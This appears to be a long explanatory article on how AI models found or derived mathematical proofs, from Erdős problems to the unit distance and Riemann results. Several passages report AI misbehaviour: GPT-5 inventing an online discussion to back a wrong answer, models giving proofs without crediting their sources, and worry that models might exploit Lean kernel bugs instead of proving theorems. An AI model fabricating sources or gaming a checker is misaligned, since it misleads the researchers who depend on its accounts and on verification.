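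Altering a step is a stricter test. If someone changes 102 to 112 and the model then answers 200, it is using the number in the text. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cites such tests, and the difficulty of the task, as ways to identify written steps that the model relies on. It cautions that the model may also do calculations it never writes down.

A network has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so a calculation that needs more steps than the layers allow has to pass through the text the model writes. Lengthy written working on a hard problem is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards. But an answer can depend on the text without following its apparent argument, as Valmeekam and Kambhampati's experiment with irrelevant steps suggests.

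This problem is less serious for a finished proof, because a mathematician or a proof checker can verify the argument however the model found it. Faithfulness matters when someone uses the model's written working to decide where an idea came from, as with the chain of thought behind the 2026 solution of the unit distance problem.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

Some researchers have looked for a general signal of reasoning instead of tracing individual sums. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for memory, such as naming a capital city. For each group, they averaged the model's internal activity at the last token of the question. The difference between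 the averages is a direction in the space of possible activity:

r = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for memory questions).

The direction r separated the two groups across several subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, activity along r correlated strongly (0.84) with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning many of the questions needed.

Hong and colleagues also pushed the models along this direction while they answered. Pushing them towards reasoning raised scores by 0.8 to 4.1 points on GSM8K's school problems and by 0.9 to 15.5 points on the reasoning questions from another test. Pushing them towards recall generally helped with memory questions. For example, when asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, Llama first reasoned that the speed would fall to a quarter of the original. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed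 does not change.

Pushing the models towards recall lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which uses new names and numbers, than on the original GSM8K questions. A slight push even raised the GSM8K scores. Hong and colleagues infer that the models may have been trained on the original questions and partly memorised the answers. That is plausible, but Długosz and colleagues found that the altered questions also contain larger numbers, so any disturbance might lower scores more on those questions.

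In August 2026, Nabi tested whether one fixed direction in a model's activity is enough to separate mathematics problems from factual questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a single direction separated them as well as a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions of the activity. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on school problems, a single direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but it was a different one. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees, and in one layer the angle was about 80 degrees.

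The directions were still related, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually be almost at right angles. But a direction measured before training can't reliably measure reasoning afterwards. Nabi did not alter the model's activity to test whether either direction affects the answers. The wording of the questions was also nearly enough to sort them, so the direction may partly reflect their subject rather than how the model answers them.

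### From small sums to proofs

All these results concern short problems and models much smaller than the leading ones. Hong and colleagues studied mainly questions with short answers, and left open whether the direction they found matters for long chains of thought. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Their method also does not show why attention picks out one part of the text over another, so they could not explain why the model used the suggested answer to the cosine problem.

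Longer texts are much harder to analyze. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a person a few hours. At three hours for every 50 words, a chain of thought of 100,000 words would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Automation could reduce that, but explanations of research proofs would also be harder to check. Researchers could compare their account of how the model adds 36 + 59 with the known rules of arithmetic, but they have no comparable list of ways to find a useful lemma.

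## Erdős problems: solutions found and solutions derived

Researchers cannot yet trace how a large model finds a research proof, but they can check whether anyone had already published the solution. If nobody had, the model did not simply recall it. Many test cases come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize.

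Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website in 2023. By August 2026 his list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. They range from central questions in number theory and combinatorics to curiosities that few people ever tried. When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). He changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some of which had been solved years earlier.

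### Ten solutions in old papers

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. The question comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many to check by hand. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

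Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Weil's post later disappeared.

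This was retrieval, since Sawhney and Sellke had told the model to search the internet for solutions. But the searches were useful, and some were difficult. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes their account of problem 1043, which concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two colleagues had asked whether this region always has a projection of length 2 or less onto some line. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, in an aside between two theorems. Even the published review of his article overlooked the aside, which relied on an earlier paper in German.

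For problem 750, GPT-5 also supplied an easy step that was missing from the paper it found. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and joined points must be given different colours. For a fixed small number ε, the question is whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though any m of its points include at least (½ − ε)m with no edges between them. The paper has a graph in which any m points include (1 − ε)m that need only two colours. GPT-5 observed that the larger colour group has at least (1 − ε)m/2 of these points, which is enough.

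### Proofs that turned out to have a source

GPT-5 does not always name its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it, in effect, how many graphs on the same n points are needed to ensure that every group of two or more points contains an odd number of edges from at least one graph. GPT-5 first insisted that the answer was about n and invented an online discussion to support this. When challenged, it proved that at least n/2 (rounded down) graphs are necessary.

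The short proof gives each of the n points a variable, which is 1 if the point is in a given group and 0 otherwise. For each graph, a quadratic polynomial in these variables is odd exactly when the group contains an odd number of edges. Suppose that n is even and that there are r graphs, with 2r less than n. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of groups with an even number of edges in every graph is itself even. The empty group and the n single points contain no edges, so they account for n + 1 of these groups, which is an odd number. There must therefore be another such group, with two or more points, so r graphs are not enough.

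Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction showing that n/2 is exactly right, and thought the result was new. They learned later that Noga Alon had posted it almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying it as his. That is likely, although the model could have found the proof independently. On other attempts it set up the same polynomials but got only a weaker bound, which would be odd if it had memorized the whole proof.

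Something similar happened with several Erdős problems. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, an amateur without advanced training, had been giving batches of problems to OpenAI's models. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a model had solved problem 333, to his knowledge the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own. Within hours, another user pointed to a solution that Erdős himself had published in 1977. Another, problem 397, turned out to match a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

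In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it a milestone because the model had worked more or less autonomously and nobody could find the same result in print. However, there were similar results with similar proofs, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance later showed that the methods of his 2014 paper also solve the problem. Problem 728 is therefore a good example of a model recalling a known method to reach an apparently new result.

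### Tao's record

By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

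These figures come from a public record that Tao started. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the record was no longer updated.

| Category | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, and no comparable earlier work identified |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, but someone later identified comparable work |
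| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, with comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI searched for earlier work |
| Formalisation | 184 | AI translated a result or proof into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the presentation |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

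The table gives a rough idea of how often an apparently new solution has a precedent. Its first two categories contain 81 problems for which nobody knew of comparable work at the outset, and such work later turned up for 24 of them (30%). That share could rise as people search further. The table can't be used to count the problems AI has solved, because one problem can appear in several categories and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results.

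Known solutions made up a higher share of the results in Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's list. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the company's AI system addressed 13 problems, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine gives four and nine, so one solution seems to have changed category.

### A 60-year-old problem and a different first step

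In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro problem 1196, a conjecture that Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had made in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number a in the set has the weight 1/(a ln a), and the weights are added up. The primes have the largest possible total, about 1.637. The conjecture was that if every number in the set is at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best proven upper bound for large x was about 1.399.

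Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, developed the model's argument into a general method. It relies on the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), which equals ln p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. Number theory textbooks prove that adding Λ(q) over all divisors q of n gives ln n. For n = 12, the divisors that count are 2, 3 and 4, and

ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 12.

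Dividing by ln 12 turns the three terms into probabilities. A random process starting at 12 can therefore divide by 2 with probability 0.28, by 3 with probability 0.44, or by 4 with probability 0.28, then repeat with the result until it reaches 1.

The process can also run upwards. It starts at 1 and repeatedly multiplies by whole numbers chosen with suitable probabilities, so each number in the chain divides the next. Such a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities of reaching its members add up to at most 1. For large n, the probability of reaching n is very close to 1/(n ln n), the weight in the conjecture, so the weights cannot add up to much more than 1.

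Alexeev and colleagues explain that earlier work had, in effect, used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, 2 and then 1. With this chain, the same argument gives a limit of only about 1.78. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Tao, a co-author of the paper, as saying that people who studied the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

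On the four-level scale, this is at least recombination. The formula for ln n was standard, but nobody seems to have applied it to primitive sets since Erdős first studied these sums in 1935. Alexeev and colleagues also used the idea to prove several other results, including a second conjecture from 1966. GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof of that conjecture in a similar run, and OpenAI's models helped with several of the other proofs. The human authors wrote and checked the final versions. GPT-5.4 Pro's original text for problem 1196 was poorly written, according to Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, and experts had to work out what it meant.

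### FrontierMath Erdős

In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) objected that most of the evidence came from uncontrolled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost, how much humans helped or how much of the solution was already in print.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026 and that is designed to fix most of these problems. Bloom chose 65 open problems that he considered interesting and difficult, and the test states them as 68 conjectures. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It cannot use the internet but has access to 476,000 mathematics papers from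 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI reports the outcome of every attempt.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none. A model that scores zero may still have some chance on such problems, since one with a 1% chance on each conjecture would fail on all 68 about half the time (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50).

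Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, usually with more money, and the model resolved three more conjectures. The table covers all the model's attempts, so its figures are not comparable with the scores above.

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the subsets of n positive whole numbers all have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
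| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts are as close as desired to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n positive whole numbers have a number of different prime factors that grows faster than ln n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
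| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, there is a two-colourable graph that others can avoid containing only if their edges grow no faster than about n^α | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and the simplest interesting case is a path through three points. A graph without such a path consists of separate pairs and single points, so it has at most n/2 edges, which matches the formula for k = 3.

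GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. For each order of the n points, it counts the edges from the first point to the others. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orders is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge has two ends that could come first. The model then showed, by building up the tree step by step, that this total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

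A model cannot solve an open problem by recalling a known solution, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Bloom had criticised earlier uses of his list because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight modifications of familiar techniques. He expects it will take time to understand how the proof of problem 571 relates to earlier work.

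The repeated attempts also provide some evidence that GPT-6 Astra derived its proofs, since a model reciting a stored proof would be more likely to give the same one every time. Its four proofs of problem 126 appear to include three different arguments, and so do its six disproofs of problem 74. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem essentially the same, but that could also happen if one approach is much easier to find than the others.

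The test may underestimate what the models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 18-page solution of the unit distance problem took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

### Checking for an earlier solution

Testers can block web search or log the pages a model opens, but neither removes papers from its training data, so the date those data end serves as a second check. Nobody knew a solution to any of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures in August 2026, which protects the first results against solutions recalled from training data. For models with later training data, Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved in the meantime.

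A literature search is necessary after a solution is produced too, and models can help with it. Bloom, Tao and others now post a note when a model has searched for an earlier solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Such a search is stronger evidence than an ordinary keyword search because a model can find an earlier solution even when it uses different terms. For example, GPT-5 found the answer to problem 515 in a paper that proved a more general theorem and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question.

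Experts can still overlook earlier work. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove one because its answer was already in the literature. In February 2026, the mathematicians behind a test called First Proof chose problems they had solved but not published. Martin Hairer, one of the group, had overlooked a partial proof of his problem in an archived copy of his own website. Lean cannot catch such cases because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

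Published prompts show whether a person supplied the main idea. Alexeev and colleagues link to the run that produced the first proof of problem 1196, and Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave the model only the problem statement. But a successful transcript does not show how many other problems someone tried, and a search through hundreds of problems will tend to pick out those that are easy or have forgotten solutions. Epoch AI therefore also published its failures, including all 172 further attempts by GPT-6 Astra on 56 conjectures.

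## Where the ideas in AI proofs of famous problems came from

The unit distance conjecture, number 90 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems, is the best case for tracing where a model's ideas came from. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine mathematicians then compared the proof with earlier work. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a simplified proof a few pages long, followed by each contributor's opinion of it.

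### Erdős's grid

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n.

In 1946 Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid, so that points one unit apart are no longer neighbours. In a grid of n points with whole-number coordinates, each point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, in directions such as (1, 8) and (7, −4), because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each pair involves two points, so the grid contains about 8n pairs at that distance. Dividing all the coordinates by √65 turns the distance into 1.

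The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the count, so 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives each point 32 partners. But each new prime is larger, so the grid has to grow faster and faster to fit the distances. Erdős's grids contain about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 must also shrink towards zero for any arrangement. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper bound, a constant multiple of n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

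OpenAI (2026) announced arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014.

This improvement appears only for extremely large n. If n is 10^100, n^0.014 is about 25, so the formula guarantees about 25 pairs per point. Erdős's grid has about 35 trillion pairs per point at that size, using the product of the 44 suitable primes up to 461. Nobody could have discovered the new arrangements by testing small sets of points with a program and looking for a pattern.

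### Fixed primes and a growing field

The model kept the grid but changed the numbers its points represent. In Erdős's grid, the point (a, b) represents the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies 1 unit from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Each suitable prime doubles Erdős's count because it offers a choice between two factors.

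The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers that extends the fractions by adding roots of a polynomial equation. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime such as 101 breaks into 2f factors that form f pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. A field of high degree therefore provides f doublings from the same prime, whereas Erdős needed a new, larger prime for each doubling.

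The simplified proof turns this into points in the plane as follows:

1. Give each number in the field f complex coordinates, one for each essentially different way of placing the field in the complex plane.
2. Take a lattice of numbers with a fixed denominator, and keep those whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre.
3. Combine the factors of 101 to make many numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly 1 unit in every coordinate.
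4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. The result is a set of points in the plane, a sort of shadow of the higher-dimensional grid.

The set has n points, where n is at most B^f, and a point is at distance 1 from at least A^f others on average. A and B stay the same as f grows. If A is greater than 1, then A^f is at least n^δ, where δ = ln A/ln B is a fixed positive power, which the conjecture ruled out. In the simplified proof, A is barely above 1 and B is very large, so δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive δ is enough to disprove the conjecture.

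A could be too small for two reasons. In fields of high degree, the lattice may become too sparse. The factors of 101 are also generally "ideals", which stand in for numbers where ordinary factorisation fails, and only some combinations of ideals correspond to a number. If the fields come from the right sequence, each effect reduces A by at most a constant factor for each increase in f. Using powers of the factors up to k gives (k + 1)^f combinations instead of 2^f, and a large enough k outweighs these losses.

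A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees such a sequence. If a group that describes these fields has d generators and at most d²/4 relations, the group is infinite, so the sequence never ends. One example in the simplified proof uses the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to control how sparse the lattice becomes, and requires 101 to split completely. The group in this example has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, which is under the limit of 25/4 = 6.25.

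### Known ingredients and a new use for them

Most of this was already in the literature.

| Ingredient | Earlier work | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice points read as Gaussian integers | Erdős's grid of 1946 | The construction to generalise |
| Endless sequences of fields whose lattices do not become too sparse | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 | Allow the degree to grow without limit |
| Primes that break up completely in every field of a sequence | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021, for infinitely many primes at once | Provide the pairs of factors |
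| Sorting combinations of ideals into classes and dividing two from the same class | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007, recording an idea shared with Michel and Soundararajan | Produces numbers of absolute value 1 |

The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a problem about the plane. Mathematicians had used the same sequences of fields since the 1980s to construct error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but those problems concern high-dimensional spaces, where a field of high degree is a natural choice. The new proof also uses ideals differently. It needs a great many numbers and works with any fixed denominator, whereas Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number and cared about the exact size of its denominator.

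The model's version was more complicated than the simplified one. It used several primes instead of one and, for reasons Alon and colleagues could not determine, a slightly more awkward type of field sequence than necessary. They call part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle". A model reproducing a finished proof would be less likely to add such complications, so they are consistent with the model having assembled the argument from parts.

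It gave no sources for the parts. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, one of the nine, objects that closely related ideas in the literature went uncredited. If a human author omitted those references, colleagues would assume the author had found the ideas independently, but a model has in some sense been exposed to the earlier work in training. Another contributor, Victor Wang, thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model using the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

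That chain of thought is useful but limited evidence. It contains the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", and the number theorist Arul Shankar reports that the model quickly tried a wide range of ideas before working methodically on the successful one. However, outside experts saw only an edited version, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Even the complete version might not reflect what led the model to its answer.

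According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers, a Fields medallist at the University of Cambridge, noted that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

### Why mathematicians had missed it

Sawin explains why number theorists had no hint that a higher degree would help. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and let the number of points grow. Every fixed field then gives the same leading estimate as the Gaussian integers, so someone who tried several fields would see no improvement and would have good reason to stop.

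Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked briefly for a counterexample, using fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of letting the degree increase, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The size of the primes, the size of the region and the number of primes that must break up have to be chosen together, and it is hard to keep an intuition for how they interact. He warns against calling the proof obvious now that it is finished.

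According to Bloom, a mathematician would have needed serious time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith that other number fields could help, and enough knowledge of class field theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the proof. He attributes the model's success to patience combined with familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for it, but nobody had a reason to assemble that group.

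Shankar gives the model the most credit, describing current systems as capable of "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck was more restrained, although his employer, OpenAI, had the most to gain from praise. He told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". They agree on the facts and differ mainly over whether a surprising use of known theory counts as an original idea. On the four-level scale from recall to a new idea, the proof is clearly a recombination, and the growing degree brings it close to the top level.

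### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers proposed a way to make such judgements depend less on words like "original". His Cambridge group measures the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Kolmogorov complexity is a standard measure of the information in a string, equal to the length of the shortest program that prints it.

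Suppose that the hints take k bits to write down and that the expert then needs time t to complete the proof. The difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of

2^k + t.

The first term is 2^k and not k because an expert without hints could try all 2^k sequences of k bits. A long hint that gives away the whole proof therefore makes the first term very large. The invented numbers below show how the two terms balance, with time in arbitrary units.

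| Length of hints, k | 2^k | Time left, t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 2,000 | 3,024 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 10 | 1,048,586 |

The difficulty here is about 3,000, because the 10-bit hint is the best compromise. Gowers acknowledges that the formula needs refining, for instance to include the time spent exploring each wrong hint.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines a book of hints in which common hints have short codes. The hint "Look for a counterexample" would take one bit if an expert thought a proof and a counterexample equally likely. But most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, which makes the hint more informative. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

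Nobody gave the model this hint. OpenAI's team asked it whether Erdős was right, and most of the thoughts that Shankar read were attempts at a counterexample.

The next hint is to generalise the best known construction. This hint applies to many problems, so its code would be short. Gowers thinks an expert given this hint would get from the square grid to the Gaussian integers, and then to other number fields, without further help.

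Sawin suggested the last hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. It is more specific, but it would take fewer bits to convey to an expert already working with number fields. It would not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise, but Gowers expects the full list of hints to be fairly short, since an expert could find many of the remaining ideas in the literature.

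Gowers compares this with the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled the related question of how few different distances n points can determine. Their proof brought surprising tools into the subject, and he guesses that an expert would have needed a considerably longer list of hints to find it. Because the number of possible hints grows exponentially with their length in bits, if one proof needed 20 bits and the other 40, the second would be about a million times harder to find by searching through hints.

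Nobody has calculated these lengths, and Gowers says that he is "speculating wildly". The measure also depends on which expert receives the hints. A combinatorialist would need a hint about class field theory that a number theorist could do without, and a model trained on the literature of both fields may need no hints about either. The problems that models solve may therefore look easy on this measure partly because models lack the specialisation that made those problems hard for people.

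Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a system reaching a counterexample by trying many things without deep insight. He still considered the paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and expected AI to solve many problems in ways that would be harder to explain away.

### Fluids that blow up

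The next famous problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that the company released a Lean proof along with a manuscript, and that the announcement started a dispute over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

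At almost the same time, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a closely related proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In their proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that they built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

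The method adds small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow, whose slower parts amplify them exponentially until they dominate. It then adds still finer waves. The fine waves hardly affect the slow ones, so the process can repeat until the flow blows up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an external force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster removed this defect with what Tao describes as significant AI input, then published much earlier than planned because of outside events.

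People had supplied the main strategy for the Euler result, which supports the view that humans deserve more of the credit. However, OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof as the product of AI, and Buckmaster called the events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The origin of the Euler method does not settle how much OpenAI's proof owed to human work. To find out, someone would have to compare the proof's argument with the literature, as was done for the unit distance proof.

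In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which is more than the prize rules require. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that experts had expected their strategy to work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The strategy was already known, but no one had managed to carry it out. Alpöge and Buckmaster also worked with Matei Coiculescu to prove blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, and they wrote that proof in a form that people can read.

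### What Lean does

All these results on fluids come with proofs in Lean. A model can call Lean while it works, as it can call Wolfram Alpha. Wolfram Alpha can work out an integral that the model cannot solve, whereas Lean checks a proof that a person or model has written.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write the numbers as 2a and 2b. It then has to name a number whose double is their sum. Lean rejects the proof if the model proposes a × b, but accepts a + b after checking that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b.

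Lean does help somewhat with finding a proof. Its main library, Mathlib, contains many known theorems, and automatic commands can fill in small steps, including the one above. Error messages show which step failed, so a model can try again instead of building on a mistake, which makes trial and error much more effective. But Lean cannot provide the idea that growing the degree of a number field might solve a problem in geometry.

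Lean relies on a small central program, called the kernel, to approve every step of a proof, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen a model do this without being asked. To remove the risk, he wrote con-leche, a separate checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result.

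### Seventeen million lines

Con-leche was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from some well-understood ones at negative even numbers. The zeros determine how far the count of primes differs from its estimate. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and a refined form of the prime number theorem's estimate is too high by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the error at that size cannot exceed about 92,000, and gives a corresponding limit for every larger number.

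On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

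- **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match.** Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- **The proof.** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other independent checkers accepted it.

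Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. One independent checker went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes, while a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Alpöge gave Claude guidance as well as a question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long passages from his note, in which he describes combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from a result from OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November, so the proof drew on a recent discovery by another company's AI as well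 as on older mathematics.

According to Quanta Magazine, the result is unusual among recent AI proofs because it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. As Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints.

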